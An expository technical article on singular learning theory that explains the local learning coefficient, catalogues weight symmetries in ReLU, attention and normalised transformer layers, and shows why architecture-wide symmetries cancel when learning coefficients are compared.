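# Weight symmetries and learning-coefficient comparisons: which symmetries cancel and which can look like learned structure

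## What does a learning coefficient measure, and what is a weight symmetry?

The local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ) is defined at a particular setting of a neural network's weights. It measures how quickly the surrounding region of nearly-as-good weights shrinks as the standard for "nearly as good" gets stricter. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings are equivalent. In the last few years, researchers have begun to use the LLC to measure how complex a trained network is and to detect when its internal organisation changes.

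A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. Symmetries can lower the LLC, sometimes far below what the parameter count would suggest. They can therefore mislead anyone who compares two LLCs to draw conclusions about what the networks have learned.

### Weights, functions and loss

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The full list of its d weights, w, is a point in d-dimensional space. Each w determines a function from inputs to outputs. A loss measures how badly that function fits the data, and training searches for a w with a low loss.

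The training loss Lₙ(w) averages the misfit over the n examples in the training set, while the population loss L(w) averages it over the whole distribution that the examples came from. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the LLC and defined it on the population loss. At a given solution, λ therefore depends on the architecture and the data distribution, but not on which examples are in the training set.

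Different weights can give the same function. Suppose we swap two neurons in the same hidden layer, together with all the weights that lead into and out of each. This gives a different point w in weight space, but the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order, so the output is unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such transformations, requires that f(g·w, x) = f(w, x) for every w and every input x, where g·w is the transformed weights. Other changes of weights preserve the function only from certain starting points, and these will cause problems later.

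Swapping neurons moves the weights in a single jump from one point to another. Other symmetries are continuous, so they can change the weights by arbitrarily small amounts while the function stays the same. Which of these symmetries a network has depends on its architecture. Continuous symmetries matter most for the LLC because it describes the immediate neighborhood of a solution.

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and every small change of the parameters alters the predictions to first order. The second condition means that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks are singular, so the textbook formulas for regular models don't apply to them.

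### The volume law

Pick a solution w₀, meaning a local minimum of the population loss, and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of those points in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, the volume settles into a definite pattern. Watanabe found this pattern for models as a whole, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single solution:

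V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the integer m ≥ 1 is the multiplicity. The multiplicity sets the power of the logarithm, and the logarithm drops out when m = 1. A lower λ means that more volume remains at small tolerances.

Two examples, each with two weights, show how λ and m can vary. In the first, the loss is w₁² + w₂². The points with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

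In the second, the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes. Take the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. A point has loss below ε if |w₁|·w₂² is less than √ε. Where |w₂| is smaller than ε^(1/4), every w₁ in the square satisfies this; where |w₂| is larger, |w₁| must be below √ε/w₂². The two parts have a total area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and the first term dominates for small ε. So λ = 1/4, again with m = 1.

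At a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the second region has an area of about 0.76 within a square of area 4. Halving the tolerance halves the disc's area but reduces the second region's by only about 15 per cent.

For a product of powers such as w₁²w₂⁴, the weight with the highest power determines λ. Here w₁² alone would give 1/2 and w₂⁴ alone would give 1/4, so λ is the smaller value, 1/4. A tie for the highest power produces the logarithm. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a²b² as the simplest case, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their contributions add up. According to *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a weight that enters quadratically contributes 1/2, one that enters to the fourth power contributes 1/4, and one that doesn't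 affect the loss contributes nothing. The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ therefore has λ = 1, although it has three weights.

In the regular case, the loss grows quadratically in every direction from the minimum. The set of points whose loss is within ε of the minimum is then an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2, where d is the number of parameters. In singular models, λ can be much smaller. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) therefore treats 2λ as an effective dimension, the number of parameters the solution behaves as if it had.

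Stretching a quadratic bowl makes it wider but changes only the constant c, not the LLC. As Hoogland and colleagues point out, a₁w₁² + a₂w₂² + a₃w₃² has λ = 3/2 for any positive coefficients. The LLC therefore does not measure curvature, and picturing a low LLC as a wide basin is slightly wrong. The same reasoning applies to any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, provided the loss is rewritten in the new coordinates. Near w₀, such a change multiplies volumes by factors that stay between two positive bounds, which cannot alter λ or m.

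Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of information. Once the weights are specified precisely enough to bring the error down to some small ε, λ is roughly the number of additional bits needed to halve that error. This is one bit for the disc and a quarter of a bit for the second example.

### A valley with one neuron

The smallest network with a sliding symmetry has one neuron and two weights. It computes q·ReLU(wx), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let the target be θ·ReLU(x), where θ is fixed and θ, w and q are all positive.

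For positive w, ReLU(wx) is the same as w·ReLU(x), so the network's output is wq·ReLU(x). The mean squared error is then (wq − θ)² times a constant that depends only on the inputs. Scale that constant to 1, and the loss is

L(w, q) = (wq − θ)²

This is zero wherever wq = θ. With θ = 2, the settings (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 1/2) are all perfect solutions, as is every other point on the curve wq = 2. Multiplying w by any positive number α and dividing q by α moves the network along this curve without changing the function it computes, so this rescaling is a weight symmetry.

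Moving along the floor is moving in a flat direction, one in which the loss does not change at all. (The floor bends, so "direction" is a little loose. A straight step along the tangent leaves the curve and costs something, though only in proportion to the fourth power of the step. Following the curve costs nothing.)

We can find λ by replacing the two weights with new coordinates u = wq − θ and v = w. Near any point of the curve this change is smooth and invertible, so it does not change λ. In the new coordinates the loss is u², which does not depend on v. The points with loss below ε form a strip around the curve whose width, and therefore area, is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. A regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1, and the symmetry accounts for the difference.

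### Free energy and the Bayesian preference for low λ

The reason to care about a low λ comes from Bayesian statistics. Instead of choosing a single w, Bayesian inference starts from a prior φ(w) over weight space and reweights it by how well each w predicts the data, which gives the posterior. The share of the posterior in a neighbourhood U of a solution is proportional to the integral of exp(−nLₙ(w))·φ(w) over U. The free energy Fₙ(U) is minus the logarithm of that integral, so a lower free energy means a larger share.

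Watanabe's theorem, in its local form, gives the free energy for large n:

Fₙ(U) = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

The two middle terms follow from the volume law. Roughly, n examples are not enough to distinguish weights whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. The posterior near w₀ therefore covers the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Up to a constant, minus the logarithm of this volume is λ log n − (m−1) log log n. In a regular model the penalty is (d/2) log n, or half a log n per parameter, and in a singular model λ replaces d/2.

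If two solutions fit the training data equally well and have the same multiplicity, the posterior odds in favour of the one with the lower LLC grow like n raised to the difference in λ. With a million examples and a difference of 1/2, the odds are 1,000, up to a constant factor that does not depend on n. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) calls this the principle of internal model selection, following Watanabe.

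The equal fit matters because the free energy multiplies the loss by n but λ only by log n. With the same million examples, a gap of 0.001 in the average loss shifts the free energy by 1,000, while a gap of 1/2 in λ shifts it by about 7. When two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC has the lower free energy. When data are scarce, this can be true even if its loss is higher, but only up to some critical n.

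In Bayesian prediction, λ also governs performance on new data. If the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected error falls as λ/n, where λ is the coefficient of the whole model, meaning the lowest value among its optimal solutions. This theorem doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, which is how networks are trained in practice. Whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is, according to Levine, a central open question. Wang and Murfet treat the correspondence as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support, which seems about right.

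### Comparing one LLC with another

Researchers cannot compute λ exactly for most networks of practical interest, so they estimate it, usually with a noisy variant of gradient descent that samples weights near the solution and records how much the loss rises. A single estimate is hard to interpret, but Lau and colleagues say they find value in comparing estimates between models with "shared context". For example, they trained ResNet18, an image classifier, several times on the same photographs, varying one setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum went with lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on test images, even though most runs had the same training loss of zero.

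Others compare checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during one training run. Hoogland and colleagues did this for a language model with about three million parameters, and used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages. In four of them, they found a recognisable change in the model's behaviour or internal structure. In the third stage, for instance, some attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) began attending to the previous token, and the LLC fell. They interpret a falling LLC as a simplification of the model's computational structure. The LLC rose during other stages of useful learning, so a lower value does not always mean that the network has learned more.

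The comparison also works between parts of one network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated a coefficient for each attention head by varying only that head's weights. Among the second-layer heads of a small transformer, those with low coefficients tended to follow simple algorithms, such as matching brackets, and those with high coefficients had memorised many common token sequences. They warn that the values may be inaccurate and rely on the ordering instead.

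Cullen and colleagues apply the idea to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, rather abruptly, starts to get new ones right. They describe this as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. Wang and Murfet trained transformers that could learn either of two algorithms for classifying bracket sequences, both perfect on the training data. They reweighted the data to raise one algorithm's LLC, which changed the proportion of networks that ended up with each algorithm.

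These results are encouraging, and in several of them the researchers checked the LLC reading against independent evidence about what the network was doing. That check is harder for larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that a pretrained language model comes with no independently identified mechanism to compare against. Without one, it is tempting to rely on the LLC alone.

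Lau and colleagues use "simpler" to mean simpler for the particular model to implement, and they constructed an example where this differs greatly from the everyday sense. A model with one weight w, between 0 and 1, outputs w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the identity is the target, λ = 1/2. If the lookup table is the target, λ = 1/16, because the eighth power means the output barely changes with w near w = 0. The random table therefore has the lower measured complexity, purely because of how the weight enters the formula. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that real networks behave more sensibly.

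Symmetry is a less contrived source of redundancy in the weights. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves that for polynomial networks, at points that satisfy a regularity condition, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry group. Symmetries therefore affect λ even before the network has learned anything. In the one-neuron valley they lower λ by 1/2 at every point of the floor, so a comparison between two such points would show no difference. Two checkpoints, runs or attention heads may be less alike, which raises the question of whether symmetry alone could make one LLC lower than another without any difference in what was learned.

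## Which weight symmetries are present at every parameter value?

A symmetry can make two solutions' LLCs differ only if it affects the solutions differently, so it matters which symmetries every solution shares. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (Hoogland, 2023) divides weight symmetries into generic and non-generic. Generic symmetries come from the architecture and hold at every w. They include permuting neurons and rescaling ReLU neurons, and Hoogland writes that they "aren't actually all that interesting". Non-generic symmetries depend on w, so a network can gain or lose them during training. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. Hoogland links changes in these symmetries to phase transitions, in which the Bayesian posterior shifts abruptly from one kind of solution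 to another, but does not derive the connection.

"Generic" also has a different meaning in mathematics, so "always-present" and "parameter-dependent" are safer names for the two kinds.

Daniel Murfet, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, made much the same division in a 2024 podcast interview, Filan's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He called some of the directions in which the weights can move without changing the function "kind of boring" and others interesting. The boring ones come from the activation functions, and they are enough to show that a network is singular. Filan suggested that if these were the only such directions, one could perhaps factor them out. Murfet agreed that they would then be a boring technicality, and said the theory is interesting because of how regions of weight space differ.

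Murfet also warned that "symmetry" is not enough to describe those differences. At some points the weights can move in either of two ways without changing the loss, but not in both at once, which Murfet calls degeneracy. An example is the origin of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, where the weights can move along either axis.

In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) give architectural symmetries a much larger role. They hypothesise that learning consists largely of jumps into and out of states that such a symmetry leaves unchanged, such as one where two neurons have identical weights and can be swapped without changing anything. This is compatible with Hoogland's division, because the swap is available at every parameter value, even though it leaves the weights unchanged only when the two neurons' weights are identical.

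### Neurons in a hidden layer

A hidden layer of h neurons computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is the activation function, W₁ and b₁ hold the incoming weights and biases, and W₂ holds the outgoing weights. Let g be an invertible h×h matrix. If there is an invertible matrix g′ such that σ(gz) = g′σ(z) for every z, then replacing W₁, b₁ and W₂ with gW₁, gb₁ and W₂g′⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. Zhao and colleagues derive the symmetries of many common layers by finding the matrices g that satisfy this condition.

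With no activation function between two layers, any invertible matrix g applied to the first layer's output can be reversed by the second layer's weights. These symmetries form a continuous family with h² dimensions, one for each entry of g. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a product UV of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix, has the same kind of symmetry. Replacing U by Ug⁻¹ and V by gV leaves UV unchanged, which gives r² dimensions if U has r columns.

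Far fewer matrices produce a symmetry when the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Permutation matrices always do if the neurons share an activation function, because σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). The new weights are PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂P⁻¹. This family is finite, with h! members for a layer of h neurons, or about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ when h = 128.

In a tanh network we can also reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a neuron, along with its bias, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Each of the h neurons can be flipped or not, which gives 2^h combinations, again a finite number.

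ReLU satisfies σ(αz) = ασ(z) for every positive α, so replacing W₁, b₁ and W₂ with DW₁, Db₁ and W₂D⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged for any diagonal matrix D with positive entries. This is the sliding symmetry of the one-neuron valley. It is continuous, with one dimension per hidden neuron, and tanh and sigmoid networks do not have it.

Li and Shen (2026) note in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that gated layers have a similar rescaling, whatever their activation function. Such a layer computes (φ(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up)W_down, where φ is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Multiplying a column of W_up by any non-zero number and dividing the matching row of W_down by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged.

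In a convolutional network, one filter serves every position in the image, so we can rescale only whole channels. Residual connections restrict rescaling further. They add a block's input to its output, so matching input and output channels must keep the same scale. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) therefore count only the inner channels of a residual block as free to rescale. They also calculate that rescaling makes close to a third of the parameters redundant in a network with one input and one hidden layer, but only about 1/(W + 1) of them in a deep network of constant width W.

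### Attention heads

An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector, each with k entries, for each position in the text. The inner product of a query and a key gives a score, and the head uses these scores to average the positions' value vectors. An output matrix W_O then maps the average back to the width of the network.

The query and key matrices affect the scores only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible k×k matrix M, we can replace W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, and M cancels in the product. In the same way, we can replace W_V by W_V M and W_O by M⁻¹W_O. Each change of basis is continuous and has k² dimensions per head. Permuting whole heads adds a finite set of symmetries.

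In a layer of width 768 with 12 heads and k = 64, the two changes of basis in each head add up to 98,304 dimensions across the layer, or one for every 24 attention weights.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) makes the query–key family much smaller. It splits each query and key into k/2 pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the position in the text. M must commute with these rotations. If the pairs rotate at different rates, M can only rotate each pair by one angle and scale it by one factor. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) both derive this. For k = 64, the query–key family therefore has 64 dimensions instead of 4,096, while the value–output family still has 4,096.

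Some models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix. These models have one query–key family per group instead of one per head, according to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026).

### Normalisation and softmax

Certain changes to the input of some layers don't affect their output, so no other weights have to compensate. Batch normalisation subtracts a neuron's average over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. If we multiply the weights into that neuron by a positive α, the factor cancels, so BN(αWx) = BN(Wx). This gives one continuous dimension of symmetry per neuron. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) works across the neurons of a layer, so only a factor common to the whole layer cancels, which gives one dimension per layer. Implementations usually add a tiny constant before dividing, to avoid division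 by zero, so the scaling symmetries are only very nearly exact.

Softmax turns a list of scores zᵢ into probabilities proportional to exp(zᵢ). Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the scores are Wx, we can therefore add the same vector to every row of W without changing the probabilities. These symmetries form a continuous family with as many dimensions as x has entries.

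The same cancellation makes a bias on an attention head's keys redundant in a model without RoPE, because the bias adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query.

### Any invertible matrix on the residual stream?

The blocks of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a vector of width d that each block reads from and adds to. Hoogland lists another generic symmetry, which multiplies everything that enters the stream by any invertible d×d matrix and applies the inverse wherever a block reads from the stream. This family would have d² dimensions, or 589,824 at width 768.

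The claim holds if the blocks read the stream only through linear maps. Standard transformers normalise the stream first, and *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats the full symmetry as exact only for idealised linear blocks. RMSNorm, a common choice in recent language models, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A general invertible matrix stretches some directions more than others, so it changes this divisor by a different factor for different inputs. No fixed weights can correct for that.

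A rotation or reflection G preserves length, however, and an overall scale g > 0 cancels. As Li and Shen write it,

RMSNorm(x·gG) = RMSNorm(x)·G

The next weight matrix can then undo G. Rotations have d(d − 1)/2 dimensions, or 294,528 at width 768, so about half of the dimensions in Hoogland's version remain.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γᵢ. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, asks which rotations and reflections are still allowed if the gains remain separate parameters that each act on one coordinate. If the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, we can only reorder coordinates and reverse their signs, which gives a finite family of 2^d·d! transformations. In the five public models Sweeney checked, no two coordinates had equal gains in every normalisation layer.

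This seems to rule out continuous rotations, but it does not remove the flat directions. Sweeney wants to move objects such as steering vectors between models coordinate by coordinate, and a rotation would mix the coordinates. The LLC depends only on whether the function stays the same. Let W be a matrix that reads the stream after the gains. If we rotate the stream by G, we can leave the gains alone and replace W by

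diag(γ)⁻¹ Gᵀ diag(γ) W

The function is unchanged, so the continuous family remains as long as no gain is zero. Models that use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token are an exception. That matrix has to rotate with the stream, so it cannot also compensate for the final gains. If those gains are distinct, no continuous rotation remains.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it divides, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) identifies the remaining rotations as those that leave this direction fixed. They have (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 dimensions, which at width 768 is only 767 fewer than under RMSNorm. Independent sign reversals are no longer symmetries. When Sweeney applied them to GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the output scores changed by 105.8. Permitted relabellings changed the scores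 of seven other models by less than 0.00013. LayerNorm also removes anything a block adds equally to all coordinates, which creates new flat directions in the weights that write to the residual stream.

The main always-present families and their sizes are:

| Symmetry | Kind | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Permuting h neurons | finite | h! |
| Sign flips, tanh | finite | 2^h |
| Rescaling, ReLU or gated layer | continuous | 1 dimension per hidden neuron |
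| Query–key change of basis | continuous | k² dimensions per head; k with RoPE |
| Value–output change of basis | continuous | k² dimensions per head |
| Weight scaling before batch normalisation | continuous | 1 dimension per neuron |
| Weight scaling before LayerNorm | continuous | 1 dimension per layer |
| Softmax shift | continuous | 1 dimension per input to the final layer |
| Rotating the residual stream, RMSNorm | continuous | d(d − 1)/2 dimensions |

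These are the sizes of the families. The orbit of a particular w, the set of weights that a family can reach from it, can have fewer dimensions. For example, rescaling a neuron whose weights are all zero leaves w unchanged.

### Are there any others?

For ReLU networks, Deng and colleagues prove that permutation and positive rescaling are the only symmetries of the whole parameter space within a broad class of smooth maps, called quasianalytic maps. A quasianalytic map is completely determined by its Taylor series at any single point. If such a map sends every parameter vector θ to one that computes the same function, it must consist of one fixed permutation together with positive rescalings, whose factors may vary with θ. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or Leaky ReLU activations and at least two channels in every hidden layer.

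Requiring the map to be quasianalytic, and not just smooth, excludes symmetries that change the weights in only part of parameter space. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one input x between −1 and 1, incoming weight w and bias b. If b ≤ −|w|, the neuron outputs zero for every x, so its outgoing weight has no effect. A smooth map could change the outgoing weight in this region and leave all weights unchanged elsewhere. It would preserve the function everywhere without being a rescaling or a permutation. A quasianalytic map cannot do this, because if it equals the identity on an open region, it equals the identity everywhere.

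Deng and colleagues also show that the count of flat directions is right. They consider a network with bounded weights and S parameters, in which H channels can be rescaled. The number of balls of radius ε needed to cover all the functions the network can compute grows like ε^(−(S−H)), with matching upper and lower bounds. Rescaling therefore removes exactly H dimensions, and no other redundancy lowers the exponent.

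The theorem concerns maps defined on all of parameter space, so it doesn't rule out two particular parameter vectors that have the same function but aren't related by permutation and rescaling. Zhao and colleagues give a small example. A single neuron ReLU(ax + b) is zero for every x at both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1), but no rescaling connects the two.

Zhao and colleagues survey theorems showing that, under known conditions, two tanh networks with the same function differ only by permutations and sign flips. For ReLU networks, they report several results that exclude extra symmetries at some parameters. One covers two-layer networks in which no two neurons switch on at the same boundary. Others show that, for certain combinations of layer widths, a set of parameters with positive volume has no extra symmetries.

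The theory is less complete for transformers. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* proves that the families above, including head permutations, are the only symmetries of a multi-head attention layer with RoPE. For stacked attention layers without softmax, Zhao and colleagues cite a full classification and a conjecture about what softmax would change. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* covers whole transformers but presents its list of symmetries as possibly incomplete.

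### Two meanings of "generic"

Hoogland calls a symmetry generic if it is present at every parameter value. Mathematicians more often use "generic" to describe the parameters, and say that a statement holds generically if the exceptions have zero volume. For Sweeney's generic gains, for instance, the relevant condition is that the gains distinguish the coordinates, which almost every choice of gains does.

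A symmetry can satisfy one of the two meanings but not the other. Rotating the residual stream while leaving the gains in place requires dividing by those gains, so the construction works at almost every parameter value but fails where a gain is zero.

Confusing them can also make parameter-dependent symmetries seem negligible. Suppose a theorem shows that generic networks of some architecture have only permutation and rescaling symmetries. Weights with any further symmetries occupy zero volume, so a random draw would almost surely miss them. But training doesn't draw weights at random, and Ziyin and colleagues report that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours solutions that a symmetry leaves unchanged, such as those with identical neurons. These solutions also occupy zero volume.

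Some parameter-dependent symmetries occupy nonzero volume in parameter space. The condition for the silent ReLU neuron, b ≤ −|w|, holds on a quarter of the (w, b) plane. If w and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the neuron is silent with probability 1/4. Changing its outgoing weight then has no effect on the network's output, which is a parameter-dependent symmetry.

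## Why do always-present symmetries cancel when two networks are compared?

Two networks with the same architecture have the same always-present symmetries. These symmetries drop out when we subtract one LLC from the other, as long as both solutions have orbits of the same dimension. Their flat directions add nothing to λ, so the LLCs contain no equal amounts to cancel. The equal amounts appear instead in d/2 − λ, the gap between λ and half the parameter count.

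### Every point of an orbit has the same λ

Let w₀ be a solution and φ an always-present symmetry. Then φ(w₀) is a solution with the same loss, and φ maps each point near w₀ to a point near φ(w₀) with the same loss. Neuron rescalings and attention basis changes are smooth maps with smooth inverses, so φ leaves λ and m unchanged, as any such coordinate change does.

In the proof that Lau and colleagues give, V(ε) is the volume of the near-optimal weights around w₀ and Ṽ(ε) the volume of their counterparts around φ(w₀). The factor by which φ magnifies small volumes, |det Dφ(w)|, stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂ near w₀, so

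c₁·V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂·V(ε)

Both volumes therefore follow the same law, up to a constant. (φ distorts the ball around w₀, but λ does not depend on the shape of the neighbourhood once it is small enough.)

The volumes can differ greatly. In the one-neuron valley with θ = 2, where the loss is (wq − 2)², rescaling by 100 connects the solutions (1, 2) and (100, 0.02). Near each solution, the weights with loss below ε form a strip of width roughly 2√ε/√(w² + q²), which is about 45 times narrower at the second solution. The largest curvature of the loss is 10 at the first and about 20,000 at the second. Yet halving ε narrows both strips by the same 29 per cent, so λ = 1/2 at both. Lau and colleagues point out that this kind of rescaling has changed curvature-based measures of complexity, and that it leaves the LLC unchanged only because the LLC is defined in the limit of small ε. This does not settle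 whether sampled estimates of the LLC are also unchanged.

Because φ preserves the output for every input, it preserves the loss on any data distribution. So every point of an orbit has the same λ for any task.

### Separating the flat coordinates

Two networks from separate training runs usually compute different functions, so they lie on different orbits. To compare them, we need to know how much an orbit contributes to λ.

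A continuous family of symmetries moves w₀ along an orbit of some dimension g. According to *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026), g is the dimension of the family minus the dimension of the stabiliser, the set of symmetries that leave w₀ where it is. Suppose for now that no continuous part of the family leaves w₀ fixed, so that the orbit has the family's full dimension. (At some solutions it has fewer, and the argument then needs changing.)

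We choose a small surface of dimension d − g that passes through w₀ and crosses the orbit without running along it. We can reach any point near w₀ in exactly one way by starting somewhere on this surface and sliding along an orbit. Let u be the d − g coordinates of the starting point on the surface, and let t be the g coordinates that measure how far we slide. Then (u, t) are smooth coordinates near w₀. Sliding never changes the loss, so the loss depends only on u, and we can write it as ℓ(u).

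In the one-neuron valley, u is wq − θ and t can be log w. Graziani constructs such coordinates for polynomial networks at any parameter where the symmetry group acts freely, meaning only the identity leaves the parameter fixed.

Take a box-shaped neighbourhood in which u ranges over a set A and t over a set T. Let V_u(ε) be the volume of the points u in A whose loss ℓ(u) is within ε of the minimum. Those points can be combined with any t in T. The volume in the original weights is therefore V_u(ε) times the volume of T, up to the bounded factor from the change of coordinates:

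c₁·vol(T)·V_u(ε) ≤ V(ε) ≤ c₂·vol(T)·V_u(ε)

A rescaling orbit extends to infinity, but the box contains only a finite piece of it, so vol(T) is finite. Since vol(T) also does not depend on ε, the exponent λ and the multiplicity m are those of ℓ(u), a loss with d − g coordinates.

Cullen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by integrating over each set of parameters that gives the same reduced coordinates. Each integral contributes a smooth positive weight, which cannot change the exponent.

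### How large can λ be?

In the u coordinates, the loss near its minimum is at most some constant C times |u|², because a smooth function has no slope at a minimum. All points within √(ε/C) of the minimum therefore have loss within ε, and they fill a ball whose volume is proportional to ε^((d−g)/2). The near-optimal volume is at least this large, which gives

λ ≤ (d − g)/2

*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) cites a more general form of this bound from Watanabe. This form requires only that varying the flat coordinates doesn't raise the loss when the other coordinates are at their solution values. The paper's example is a three-parameter mixture of two binomial distributions. When both components match the truth, the mixing weight has no effect, so the bound is 2/2 = 1. The actual value is 3/4, because one of the two remaining coordinates enters the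 loss to the second power and the other to the fourth.

Equality holds if the loss is quadratic in every direction of u, so that the model is regular once we remove the symmetry. Several exact results have this form. In the quadratic networks that Cullen and colleagues study, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α² leaves the function unchanged. At typical exact solutions of networks that are not too wide, a neuron with *a* incoming and *b* outgoing weights therefore adds (*a* + *b* − 1)/2 to λ instead of (*a* + *b*)/2. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) considers networks whose activation raises its input to a high power. The dimension of the set of functions that such a network can compute is its number of parameters minus its number of hidden neurons.

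*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) shows that a ReLU network's functional dimension, the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter its function, is at most its parameter count minus its number of hidden neurons. Deng and colleagues report that fully connected networks reach this limit at some parameter values if their input and hidden layers all have width at least two.

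Attention has a larger family of symmetries, and here too there is an exact formula. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, train only the query and key matrices of an attention block, which has to reproduce the attention patterns of a "teacher" block. If the matrices have shape D × k, there are 2Dk weights, and the changes of basis form a family with k² dimensions. When the teacher's query–key product has rank k and the data can reveal every small change in that product, they prove that

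λ = (2Dk − k²)/2, with m = 1

For D = 256 and k = 32, this gives λ = 7,680, while half the parameter count is 8,192. The formula depends only on the shape of the matrices, so under these conditions two such blocks will have equal LLCs even if they learn entirely different attention patterns.

### Differences in λ need no correction

We can now divide the gap to half the parameter count into two parts:

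d/2 − λ = g/2 + [(d − g)/2 − λ]

The term g/2 comes from the always-present symmetries and is the same for every solution whose orbit has dimension g. The bracket, which is never negative, measures how much more degenerate the loss is than those symmetries require. Only the bracket can vary between solutions with the same architecture and orbit dimension.

A toy loss makes the bookkeeping concrete. Suppose a network has two positive weights, w and q, and its loss depends only on their product p = wq, through (p − 1)²(p − 2)⁴. Every point with wq = 1 or wq = 2 is a solution. Near the first curve the loss is approximately (p − 1)², so λ = 1/2, and near the second it is approximately (p − 2)⁴, so λ = 1/4. We can compare this with a network that has p as its only weight and therefore has no rescaling symmetry:

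| Solution | λ, either network | Gap with weights w and q | Gap with the single weight p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| p = 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The symmetry raises both gaps by 1/2 and does not change either value of λ. The difference of 1/4 between the solutions is the same in every column.

So we don't need to correct for these symmetries when we subtract one LLC from another within an architecture, or when we take ratios of λ, but we do when we take ratios of gaps. In the two-weight network, the solution at p = 1 has no extra degeneracy once the architectural 1/2 is subtracted from its gap. Without that correction, the gap at p = 2 is one and a half times the gap at p = 1, which suggests that both solutions are substantially degenerate.

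λ already excludes the flat coordinates, so subtracting g/2 from it would remove them twice. Lau and colleagues describe the freedom to rescale ReLU neurons as "superfluous" and argue that it should ideally not affect a measure of complexity.

Graziani gives a lower limit on the bracket for polynomial networks. Suppose small weight changes at a solution can alter the function, to first order, in only r independent ways, where r is less than d − g. Then λ ≤ (d − g + r)/4, so the bracket is at least (d − g − r)/4. Each missing direction therefore lowers λ by at least 1/4 on average. This is expected, because a direction with no first-order effect on the function enters the loss at the fourth power or higher. Graziani again assumes that the symmetry group acts freely at the solution, so the always-present symmetries account for none of this reduction.

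Always-present symmetries also do not affect the Bayesian preference between two solutions. Relative to a regular model with d parameters, they reduce the λ log n penalty in the free energy by the same amount, (g/2) log n, for both.

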